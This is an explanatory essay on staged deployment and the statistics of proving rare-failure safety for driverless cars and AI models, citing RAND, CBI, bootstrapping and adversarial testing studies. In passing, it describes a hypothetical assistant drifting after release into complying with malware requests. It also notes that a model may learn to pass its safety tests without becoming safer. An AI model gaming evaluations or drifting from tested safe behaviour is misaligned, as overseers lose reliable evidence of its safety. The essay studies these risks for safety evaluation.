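Supporters of staged deployment make four assumptions, each of which can be false: the system's first failures will be mild and happen while few people use it; the developer will notice these failures and be able to reverse their effects; the developer will expand use of the same system it tested; and the new conditions will be similar to those the system has already handled. If all four hold, the system can reach difficult conditions without exposing many people to an unknown danger at once.

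*Failures appear early, in mild forms.* Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard once every 10,000 miles and crash once every million. Over 50,000 test miles, the company would expect about five hard-braking events but would have only a 5% chance of seeing a crash. The hard braking gives it a chance to find the fault before a crash. If the fault caused crashes without earlier signs, the company would probably not notice it in those 50,000 miles.

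The premise is also false if the cause of a failure is missing from the early stages. Perfect driving on dry roads doesn't reveal a fault that appears only on ice. An agent that can only read files can't delete the wrong one, but it might recommend deleting it, which would be a useful warning if someone read the recommendation. Other failures require a large fleet. One stalled taxi is a nuisance, but several on the same street could block a fire engine. The California DMV requires companies to report whether several of their vehicles stalled at the same time and blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other.

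*The developer can detect early failures and reverse them.* Detection depends partly on what companies count as a failure. California used to require companies to report every time the autonomous mode switched off, even when a test driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports did not provide meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers prompted by a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This should remove many irrelevant events, but someone has to decide which takeovers qualify. A driver who takes over early may also prevent the mild failure that would have revealed a fault.

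The reports are monthly, so a company has until 15 September to tell the DMV about a system failure on 1 August. The company can see its own records sooner, but a regulator relying on these reports might not learn of a problem until after the fleet had grown.

A chatbot's failure may go unnoticed, because a user who receives a plausible but wrong drug dose has no reason to report it. Even a failure that someone detects at once may cause harm that can't be undone, such as a death or a leaked document. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and OpenAI has paused an internal deployment. But a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) cannot recall the copies.

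The system that a developer deploys in wider conditions is rarely identical for long to the one it tested, because developers test partly to find faults and then fix them. It is more realistic to assume that the changes are small and that the developer retests whatever they might affect. California requires an amended permit for seven listed changes, which include a new vehicle model but not a software update to an existing one. An update that leaves the other listed items unchanged therefore does not require an amended permit, even if it changes how the car behaves at every junction.

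Systems that keep learning after release are the hardest case for this premise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts them with today's usual systems, whose weights developers freeze before evaluation. Users then receive the version that evaluators tested, at least until the next update. If a model's weights change with every conversation, it soon differs from the tested version.

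The article gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. CodeBot refuses to write malware during its evaluation. After release, some users object to its refusals, and many of them have legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns to give in to objections more often, although nobody has attacked it or intended the change. After six months, CodeBot has changed so much that the results of its original refusal test no longer apply.

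Slow changes are easy to miss. Suppose CodeBot complies with 1% of dangerous requests at release, and the rate grows by a tenth each month. After six months it is nearly 1.8%, although no single month's increase would look alarming. Developers therefore need to compare the current model with the version that passed the evaluation as well as with last month's model. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state and retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from those that maintain safe behaviour. None of these methods is fully developed, and a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

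For staged deployment, the speed of learning matters most. Results from one stage may still be a reasonable guide to the next if the model changes little during that stage, but if it changes substantially every week, a three-month trial mostly produces evidence about models no longer in use. The article's author thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most capable models.

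A milder version of the problem already exists in assistants that store memories or retrieve documents. The article treats these memories and documents as a separate matter because they leave the weights unchanged and developers can delete them, which makes any problems they cause easier to fix. But on Zhao's broader definition of a system, an assistant with six months of stored notes is no longer quite the one the developer tested.

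Small steps make it more likely that the next stage will resemble the last, but a step that looks small can greatly change the danger. Under California's 15 mph allowance, for example, a company could raise its cars' maximum speed from 35 to 50 mph without triggering the speed rule, but their braking distance would roughly double. Likewise, permission to write files may look like a minor addition to permission to read them, but it means a mistake can damage a file instead of only producing a wrong answer.

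The people who use or attack a system may also change as deployment expands. Early riders are volunteers who may forgive an odd route or a long wait, and attackers have more reason to study a product once millions of people use it. California's extra test miles reduce the need to assume that new roads resemble old ones, because the company must test on the new roads before it offers rides there. But a test fleet can't reproduce every change that comes with public use, such as thousands of passengers leaving a stadium at once.

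## Statistical theory: what safe operation in one setting says about another

A developer that widens deployment treats a record of safe operation as evidence about future operation. Statisticians can measure the strength of that evidence most easily when the system and the mix of situations it meets stay the same, and every mile or task carries the same chance of failure, whatever happened before it. Even under these favourable assumptions, it takes a great deal of testing to show that a failure is very rare.

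### One unchanging setting

If a car has probability $p$ of causing a death on any given mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ keeps driving until a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

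A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 tasks therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would support the same claim about crashes.

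The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they allow for no deaths. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Passing the test shows only that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars.

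This problem arose earlier in aviation, where regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. The formula then requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recounts the debate that followed in the 1990s. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) both concluded that no feasible test could support such a claim.

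Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a failure-free record alone is weak evidence of future reliability. An assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli examined a popular way around this problem, in which several teams write separate programs for the same job and engineers multiply the programs' failure probabilities together. This works only if the programs fail independently. Programs from separate teams often fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't would take as much testing as verifying the original claim.

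### Adding what an assessor already believes

The 95% in these calculations means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular car is within the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the car was safe. Bayesian inference starts from such a prior belief and updates it with the test results.

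When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea behind conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

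Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply CBI to driverless cars. Their assessor states two beliefs before road testing:

- With probability $\theta$, the car meets an engineering goal, a failure rate of at most $\epsilon$. Simulations, past experience with similar systems, or checks on a simple backup that brings the car to a stop could support this belief.
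- The rate is certainly not below some tiny floor, such as $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

Their Theorem 1 finds the worst prior that fits these beliefs, which puts all the probability on two failure rates. If the test produces no failures, the good car (probability $\theta$) only just meets the goal, and the bad car (probability $1-\theta$) is only just worse than the limit $p$ that the company wants to claim. A terrible car would soon have crashed, so a clean record would rule it out. The worst case instead includes a car slightly over the limit, because that car is much harder to tell from a safe one.

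After $n$ miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In the paper's example, the company wants to claim that its car is as safe as the average human driver, and its engineering goal is to make the car 100 times safer than that. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, they have to slightly more than double, to 19 to 1, which takes about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to increase 171-fold, which takes 476 million such miles.

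The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90%. A company that claims 90% is relying on a judgement about its engineering in place of those road miles, and someone has to check that judgement. Zhao and colleagues think 90% is reasonable when the learned software has a simple backup system that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. It would be hard to defend for a car whose safety depends on the learned software alone.

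The advantage also disappears after a failure. With the same 90% prior, the theorem requires about 1.56 billion miles if one death occurs, over twenty times as many as before. Under the worst prior, a death is now close to impossible for the good car, so one death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. With RAND's method, which uses no prior, one death raises the requirement only from 275 million miles to 435 million.

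Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is cautious for every purpose. The worst prior for a claim that the rate is below a limit is different from the worst prior for predicting the average number of deaths, so an assessor who uses the first to predict deaths will be too optimistic.

### A new city or a new version

If the company takes its car from City A to City B, there are two unknown failure rates, one for each city. The record from City A is evidence about City B only if the assessor assumes some connection between the two rates. Zhao and colleagues assume there is a probability $\varphi$ that the car is no more dangerous in City B than in City A. The same mathematics applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

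Their Theorem 2 again finds the least favourable prior, which now has three possibilities:

| Probability | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi + \theta - 1$ | Just meets the engineering goal | Just meets the engineering goal |
| $1-\theta$ | Just over the limit | Just over the limit |
| $1-\varphi$ | Almost perfect | Just over the limit |

If the car drives $n_A$ miles in City A and $n_B$ in City B without a death, and $p_l$ is the floor, the confidence that it is safe enough for City B is at least

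$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

Driving in City A gradually rules out the car that is over the limit in both cities. Only driving in City B can rule out the car in the last row of the table, because a car that is almost perfect in City A would produce a clean record there however badly it drove in City B.

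Zhao and colleagues work through a car with 69 million clean miles in City A, the same 90% confidence in the engineering goal, and the same target of 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The further miles it needs in City B depend sharply on $\varphi$:

| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Clean miles still needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
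| 80% | About 170 million |
| 10% or less | No amount is enough |

A doubt of one in a hundred about the move adds 19 million miles of required driving. At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A, even though it now has more evidence. Zhao and colleagues explain that the City A assessment started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the City B assessment starts with only a weaker belief about how the cities compare. By their formula, at 80% confidence the company needs at least about 160 million miles in City B, however far it has driven in City A. At 99% confidence, about 93 million clean miles in City A would remove the need for any in City B.

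An extremely long clean record in City A can even reduce confidence that the car is safe in City B. Many billions of miles without a death suggest that the car is safer in City A than its designers aimed for. The best-fitting explanation is then that it is almost perfect there, and under the worst possible prior, a car that is almost perfect in City A is unsafe in City B. The effect depends on taking that prior literally, and an assessor could remove it by justifying a further belief about how the death rates in the two cities move together.

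This method suits a move to a less stressful environment, such as from a crowded centre to quiet suburbs, where an assessor can defend a high value of $\varphi$. Staged deployment usually moves to more stressful environments, and few people would say with 99% confidence that a car is no more dangerous on icy roads than on dry ones. A weaker assumption, that the new setting is at most ten times as dangerous, may be easier to defend. But to show that the rate in the new setting is below the human rate, the company must then show that the rate in the old setting is below a tenth of the human rate, which takes 2.75 billion miles by RAND's method. The factor of ten would still be an assumption, because miles driven in the old setting can't establish it.

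### Expanding in steps

Companies start carrying passengers before they have driven hundreds of millions of miles. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) illustrated why a cautious start still makes sense. In the example, 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, and the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model's first flight faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk falls to about 1 in 7 million, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then.

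The result is less comforting if the bad models crash once in 1,000 flights instead. More than a third of them would survive 1,000 flights, and the risk of a crash on the next flight would still be about 1 in 25,000. A short period of operation usually reveals frequent failures, but it often misses failures that happen only about once in a period of that length.

Bishop and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method for planning deployment, which they call confidence bootstrapping. They ask how likely the system is to get through its next stretch of operation without a mishap, rather than what its failure rate is. A company can support this more modest claim much earlier, and each safe stretch then justifies a longer one.

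Their simplest version needs one prior belief, the probability $P$ that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, let $q$ be its chance of a mishap on each mile. After $T$ safe miles, the probability of driving another $kT$ safely is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{(k+1)T}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T}}$$

Nobody knows $q$, so the method uses the value that makes this probability smallest. Take a car with a million safe miles and $P = 0.9$. A fault that caused a mishap every 10,000 miles would have done so already, while one that caused a mishap every billion miles would probably not cause one in the next five million either. The probability is lowest for a fault between these two, at about one mishap in 2.7 million miles. Even if any fault in the car causes mishaps at that rate, the car has a 94% chance of driving the next five million miles safely.

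Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior belief that different plans require:

| Next stretch, relative to past safe operation | Needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times as long | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times as long | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

After a period of safe operation, an assessor's confidence that the system will be safe for another period of the same length can rise from 82% to 95%. If the future period is 100 times as long, the safe operation adds almost nothing, so the assessor must be nearly as confident before the test as after it.

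In one example, a company is 80% confident that its test cars have at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of avoiding accidents in each stage. It can then make each stage up to three times as long as all its past driving. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If the fleet then stays at nine, the 13 vehicle-months already driven justify another 39, which would take the fleet a little over four months. This approximation holds only for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

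Past safe operation justifies confidence in a limited amount of future operation, and a growing fleet gets through that amount sooner. If the limit is five times the operation so far, a fleet of constant size can look five years ahead after one year, but a fleet that grows at a steady rate can look only about a year and a half ahead. In another example, five vehicles run safely on a restricted site for two years, and then a factory starts to deliver ten more a month. The period in which the company can be 95% confident of no mishap drops to 10 months. If the factory delivered three a month for the first year, the period would drop only to 15.4 months. The company can use such figures to decide how quickly to expand.

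These calculations cover adding more vehicles that do the same work. Bishop and colleagues assume that the environments, times of operation and kinds of trip stay the same, so a company can use their method to decide whether to add 100 cars but not whether to add freeways. The miles already driven are evidence about freeway safety only under an assumption about how the two settings compare, as with City A and City B. Bishop and colleagues expect their model to fit trucks in a mine or trains on a closed line much better than cars on public roads.

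The prior is also a problem for language models. Everyone expects a chatbot to make some mistakes, so for mistakes in general $P$ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The method can be extended to a belief that the failure rate is very low but not zero. A developer might be able to defend that belief for one severe and well-guarded kind of failure, such as an agent deleting a database that its account cannot reach.

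### Failures in streaks and records without detail

All these calculations treat each mile or task as an independent trial, but real failures often cluster. A storm can make a car err repeatedly for an hour, and one corrupted file can spoil everything an agent does afterwards. A long safe run may then mean only that the system has not yet encountered something that triggers a cluster of failures.

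Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, build this doubt into CBI. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not run the test, because even a perfect record will eventually lower that confidence. As a failure-free run grows longer, the least favourable explanation becomes that the system is in an unusually easy stretch. In some cases a few isolated failures are more reassuring than none, because they are evidence that the test reached situations where the system can fail and that failures there do not trigger others.

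Real records are also incomplete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that watches a car's driving software and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. The log may record which of these happened, or only that the monitor failed.

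If the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference, and every version of their calculation requires the same number of correct decisions. After one failure, the versions diverge:

- An assessor who knows only that something failed can win back the lost confidence with a finite and sometimes modest number of further correct decisions.
- An assessor who knows the type of failure, and who had assumed only a floor for the total failure rate, can never win it back. The earlier beliefs allowed for a good monitor that never makes that type of error, so one such error can rule the good monitor out.
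- An assessor who knows the type and had also assumed that neither type could be rarer than one in $10^{15}$ can win it back, but for the longest records needs about a thousand times as many further decisions as an assessor who ignores types.

The infinite requirement comes partly from extreme pessimism, and a small extra belief removes it. In practice, an assessor can follow a cautious method correctly and still be too optimistic, because the method gives a cautious answer only for the data supplied. When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that could make up the total and keeping the worst answer. Their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

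They also discuss Popov's comparison of two ways to assess a driverless car. One accounted for the car's different modes of operation, and the other used CBI but treated all operation alike. CBI did not always give the more cautious result. A record that combines easy and hard driving can therefore mislead in the same way as one that combines failure types.

### Reweighting and its limit

If the record does separate the kinds of situation, testers can do better than assume that one setting is "no worse" than another. They can reweight the results. Each test case $x$ receives a weight equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test:

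$$\text{failure rate in use} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\!\left[w(x)\,F(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Here $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on the case and 0 if it succeeds. In a test of 100,000 cases with 2% hard ones, the imaginary system from the first section fails 98 times on ordinary cases and 400 times on hard ones. If hard cases make up 20% of use, each hard failure counts 10 times and each ordinary one about 0.82 times. The weighted total is 4,080 failures, or about 4.1% of the test cases, which is the correct failure rate in use.

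Besides stable failure rates within each kind of situation, the formula requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every situation that occurs in use has some chance of appearing in the test. If the test contains no hard cases, their weight would be 0.2 divided by zero. A program that adds up only the cases it has will not report this problem. It will give the ordinary cases a weight of 0.8 and return a failure rate of 0.08%, lower than the 0.1% in the test itself, because it in effect counts every missing case as a success. The data can establish only that the rate lies between 0.08% and 20.08%.

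Slight overlap is nearly as bad as none. If one test case in 10,000 is hard, a test of 100,000 has about ten hard cases, each with a weight of 2,000. Each failure among them raises the estimated failure rate by two percentage points. A standard measure, the effective sample size, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 250, so the 100,000 cases provide roughly as much information as 250 drawn from actual use. The usual remedy, covered in the next section, is to test more hard cases on purpose.

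Reweighting also looks useless after a perfect record, since zero failures stay zero under any weights. But the weights still limit how dangerous the new setting can be. No situation counts more than the largest weight, $w_{\max}$, so

$$\text{failure rate in use} \le w_{\max} \times \text{failure rate in the test}$$

Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of driving in City A and 20% in City B, and the cities are otherwise alike. The largest weight is then 20, because heavy rain is 20 times as common in City B. The car's 275 million clean miles show that it is no worse than a human driver in City A, but it could still be 20 times worse in City B, because all the remaining danger could lie in the rain. By this method, the company would need 5.5 billion clean miles in City A to show the same for City B. If City A never had heavy rain, the weight would be infinite and no number of miles there would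 be enough.

Machine-learning researchers have a more general result for cases where overlap fails or nobody can calculate the weights, as with photographs or free text. Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), bound the error of a model $h$ in a second setting by three terms:

$$\text{error}_2(h) \;\le\; \text{error}_1(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_1, D_2) \;+\; \lambda$$

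The first term is the model's error in the original setting, which ordinary testing measures. The second measures how much the two settings differ for models of the same type. Two such models may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and the term is the largest such difference across all pairs. Testers can estimate it from unlabelled examples of both settings, such as photographs from City B that nobody has annotated with the right answers.

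The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error in both settings of the single model that would do best across the two:

$$\lambda = \min_{h'} \left[\text{error}_1(h') + \text{error}_2(h')\right]$$

$\lambda$ is small if one model could do well in both settings and large if the settings require different answers. Suppose a flashing green light gives a car priority over oncoming traffic in City A but not in City B. Photographs from the two cities look the same, and 10% of them show such a light. The second term is then zero, but any model that reads the light correctly in one city misreads it in the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%. A model with a perfect score in City A would fail on a tenth of the photographs in City B.

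Neither data from City A nor unlabelled photographs from City B could reveal this, however much we collected. Someone has to get the right answers for City B, either by labelling examples or by reading its traffic rules. People often assume that $\lambda$ is small because the two settings resemble each other. That is often sensible for two sets of street scenes, but the test has not checked it.

The bound is also too coarse for very rare failures. Even if the second term is only 0.1%, it allows 100,000 failures per 100 million cases, far above a target of one. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large value does not mean that the model will do badly. Once a tester has labelled examples from the new setting, testing the model on them directly is usually better. By the formula at the start of this section, if the model makes no errors on 300 random cases from City B, the tester can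 be 95% confident that its error rate there is at most 1%, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

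## Rare cases against total test volume

A tester who knows which situations are hard can test them on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. Suppose hard cases make up 0.1% of a system's use. The system fails in 2% of them, but in only one ordinary case in a million. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.02 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000021$$

or about 2.1 failures per 100,000 uses, and 95% of those failures happen in hard cases. The table compares four tests of this system. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance alone causes, as a percentage of the rate.

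| Test | Expected failures | Rate it measures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 random cases | 2.1 | Overall | 69% |
| 1,000,000 random cases | 21 | Overall | 22% |
| 1,000,000 ordinary cases, no hard ones | 1 | Ordinary cases | 100% |
| 1,000 hard cases | 20 | Hard cases | 22% |

With 100,000 random cases, the tester has a 12% chance of seeing no failures. A random million contains about 1,000 hard cases, which produce nearly all of its failures, so testing only the 1,000 hard cases yields about as many failures as testing the full million. The tester skips the other 999,000 cases, which would have produced about one failure in total.

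To turn the hard-case rate into an overall rate, the tester needs two more figures, which the 1,000 hard cases can't supply. One is the share of uses that are hard cases. If that share is 1% rather than the assumed 0.1%, the overall rate is about 20 per 100,000, nearly ten times the estimate, and testing more hard cases would not reveal the mistake. The share is much easier to measure than a failure rate because the tester doesn't have to wait for failures. At a share of 0.1%, 100,000 logged uses should include about 100 hard cases, enough to estimate the share to within about 10%. But someone must be able to recognise hard cases in the log, which is easy for heavy rain and difficult for an ambiguous request.

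The other missing figure is the failure rate in ordinary cases. If ordinary cases failed once in 10,000 instead of once in a million, the overall rate would be about 12 per 100,000, nearly six times the estimate. The formula for clean records in the previous section shows that ruling out even a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 ordinary cases without a failure. So 1,000 chosen cases can replace a million only if the tester already has good evidence that ordinary cases almost never fail.

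### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to test hard cases more often and still estimate the overall failure rate. The tester chooses a test distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failure, as in the previous section, by the case's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derive the test distribution that gives the most precise estimate. If $p(x)$ is how often case $x$ occurs in use and $f(x)$ is the probability that the system fails on it, the best frequency in the test is

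$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

In the worked example, hard cases fail 20,000 times as often as ordinary ones. The tester should therefore oversample them by a factor of $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$, which makes them about 12% of the test. To correct for the oversampling, each failure in a hard case counts as 1/124 of a failure. With 100,000 cases, the relative standard error of the overall rate falls from 69% to 17%. Random testing would need about 1.6 million cases to match that, or 16 times as many. This reduction is much smaller than the thousandfold one above because this test also checks the ordinary cases.

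The best test for such a system is 88% ordinary cases. A test made up of 95% hard cases, to match the share of failures that occur in them, would include only about 4,800 ordinary cases. If ordinary cases had a true failure rate of one in 10,000, the tester would more likely than not see no failures among them and miss the main source of danger.

The formula also requires knowing $f(x)$ for every case, but a tester who knew that wouldn't need the test, so in practice the tester guesses. A poor guess doesn't bias the estimate as long as every case that can fail has some chance of selection, but it can make the estimate vary widely from test to test. If the guess rates a dangerous case as safe, most tests will miss it and give too low a failure rate, while an occasional test will include it with a huge weight and give far too high a rate.

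### Learning where to look from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found a practical source of guesses. They tested AI agents on two simulated tasks, driving around a track without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid figure on its feet. The fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 trials. A tester who chose starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's whole training took.

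The agent failed too rarely for its failures to reveal much about where it was weak. But earlier versions had failed often during training, and the developers already had the records. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those records to predict which starting positions were likely to lead to failure. Their search program drew a batch of possible starting positions, ran the agent from the one the network rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent failed.

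They also used the network to choose cases for importance sampling. The table gives the number of trials needed for each purpose. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates had to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Purpose | Random testing | Guided testing | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
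| Driving | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Finding a failure is much easier to speed up than estimating a failure rate. A search can stop at the first weakness, but an estimate has to cover every way the agent can fail, including those the network rates as unlikely. Finding failures quickly is therefore poor evidence that a system fails often, as with the humanoid, which fell after about 33 guided trials but was still standing at the end of 99.999% of random ones.

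Guided testing also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of these versions, so it could not rank them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen on average.

This method depends on the final agent failing in ways related to the failures of earlier versions. If the last stage of training introduced a new weakness, the network would direct testing away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they produce at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It does more to limit wasted effort than to catch missed dangers, because a weakness that is both new and rare could escape both kinds of test.

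### Adversarial traffic

Driving on real roads is harder to test in this way than driving alone around a track. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, and that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. They call this the curse of rarity. The older "curse of dimensionality" makes the problem worse, because the number of possible situations explodes as more variables are added. A drive of a few minutes involves thousands of choices by dozens of road users.

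Importance sampling alone becomes unreliable when the tester alters the odds of many choices in one drive, because the drive's weight is the product of the weights of all those choices. A hundred modest alterations can produce weights that differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few drives then dominate the average. Earlier methods avoided this by testing only short scenes, such as one car cutting in front of another.

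In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found a way to test long drives by altering only the few manoeuvres that matter. This is plausible because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

They first built a simulation of normal traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Then, at each one-second step of a simulated drive, their program works as follows:

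1. It scores every manoeuvre that each nearby car could make. The score is how often human drivers make that manoeuvre in that situation, multiplied by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test.
2. If no car has a positive score, everyone drives normally. Otherwise the car with the highest total score becomes the adversary for that second.
3. It draws the adversary's manoeuvre from a mixture of normal driving and the high-scoring manoeuvres. The other cars continue to drive normally.

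The scores have to combine frequency with danger, since a score for danger alone would favour manoeuvres that no real driver attempts. A program estimates the probability of a crash through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It earns a reward when a crash happens and works backwards to find which earlier manoeuvres made the crash likely. Testers usually can't see inside the software of the car under test, so the program trains against a simple model of how such a car might drive.

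The tester recovers the normal crash rate by weighting each crash. Suppose real drivers would cut in at a given moment once in 10,000 times, but the adversary does so half the time. A crash that follows the cut-in counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If the same drive includes a second cut-in with the same odds, the weights multiply and the crash counts as 0.00000004.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one that followed standard models of driving behaviour and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each run covered 400 metres, and they repeated the runs until they had estimated the crash rate to within about 30%.

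| Simulated car | Miles per crash in normal traffic | Runs in normal traffic | Runs in adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving models | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Learned driver | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car, but the learned driver crashed in 4.6% of runs, nearly 300,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the total crash rate agreed with the rate from normal traffic, as did the separate rates for five types of crash, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes. The agreement across crash types is the best evidence for the method, because a program that had found only one easy way to cause crashes would have got some of the five rates wrong.

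Feng and colleagues call the result unbiased, meaning that it matches the crash rate in their simulation of normal traffic. That simulation is based on recordings from dry highways in daylight. Its drivers choose their manoeuvres independently and finish every lane change within one second. Testing with adversarial traffic can estimate the simulated crash rate thousands of times faster, but it adds no information about rain, pedestrians or drivers who react to each other in ways that the simulation leaves out.

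A later study in *Nature* tested a real automated car instead of a simulated one. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how the car drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, one urban and one highway. It responded to the virtual traffic as though it were real, so an adversarial virtual vehicle could cut in without endangering anybody. To train the adversaries, the researchers removed long stretches of predictable driving from the data and kept the dangerous moments. The university gives the reduction in testing as a factor of one thousand in its headline, but as 99.99% of test miles, a factor of ten thousand, in its text. Both figures are relative to normal traffic in the simulation, and the track tests cannot show that real drivers would produce the same crash rate.

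The speed-up also depends on how well the stand-in matches the car under test. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained adversarial traffic against a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car they were testing. The traffic learned manoeuvres that would make a cautious driver crash, so the tests seldom reached situations where only a bolder driver would crash. The estimated crash rate never converged to the true rate. In a real test, the testers might not have noticed the error because they would have had no true rate to compare against.

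Yang and colleagues corrected this by using three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and conservative styles. With equal weight on each, tests of three cars reached the right crash rates 27 to 36 times faster than tests in normal traffic. When the program also learned during testing which stand-ins best resembled the car, the speed-up rose to 43 to 46 times. These speed-ups are far below the 500 and 6,000 times in the 2021 study, although the traffic scenes and cars also differed. A company with several previous versions of its software has better stand-ins than an outside regulator, so it can probably reduce its testing more.

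### Forecasting a language model's worst response

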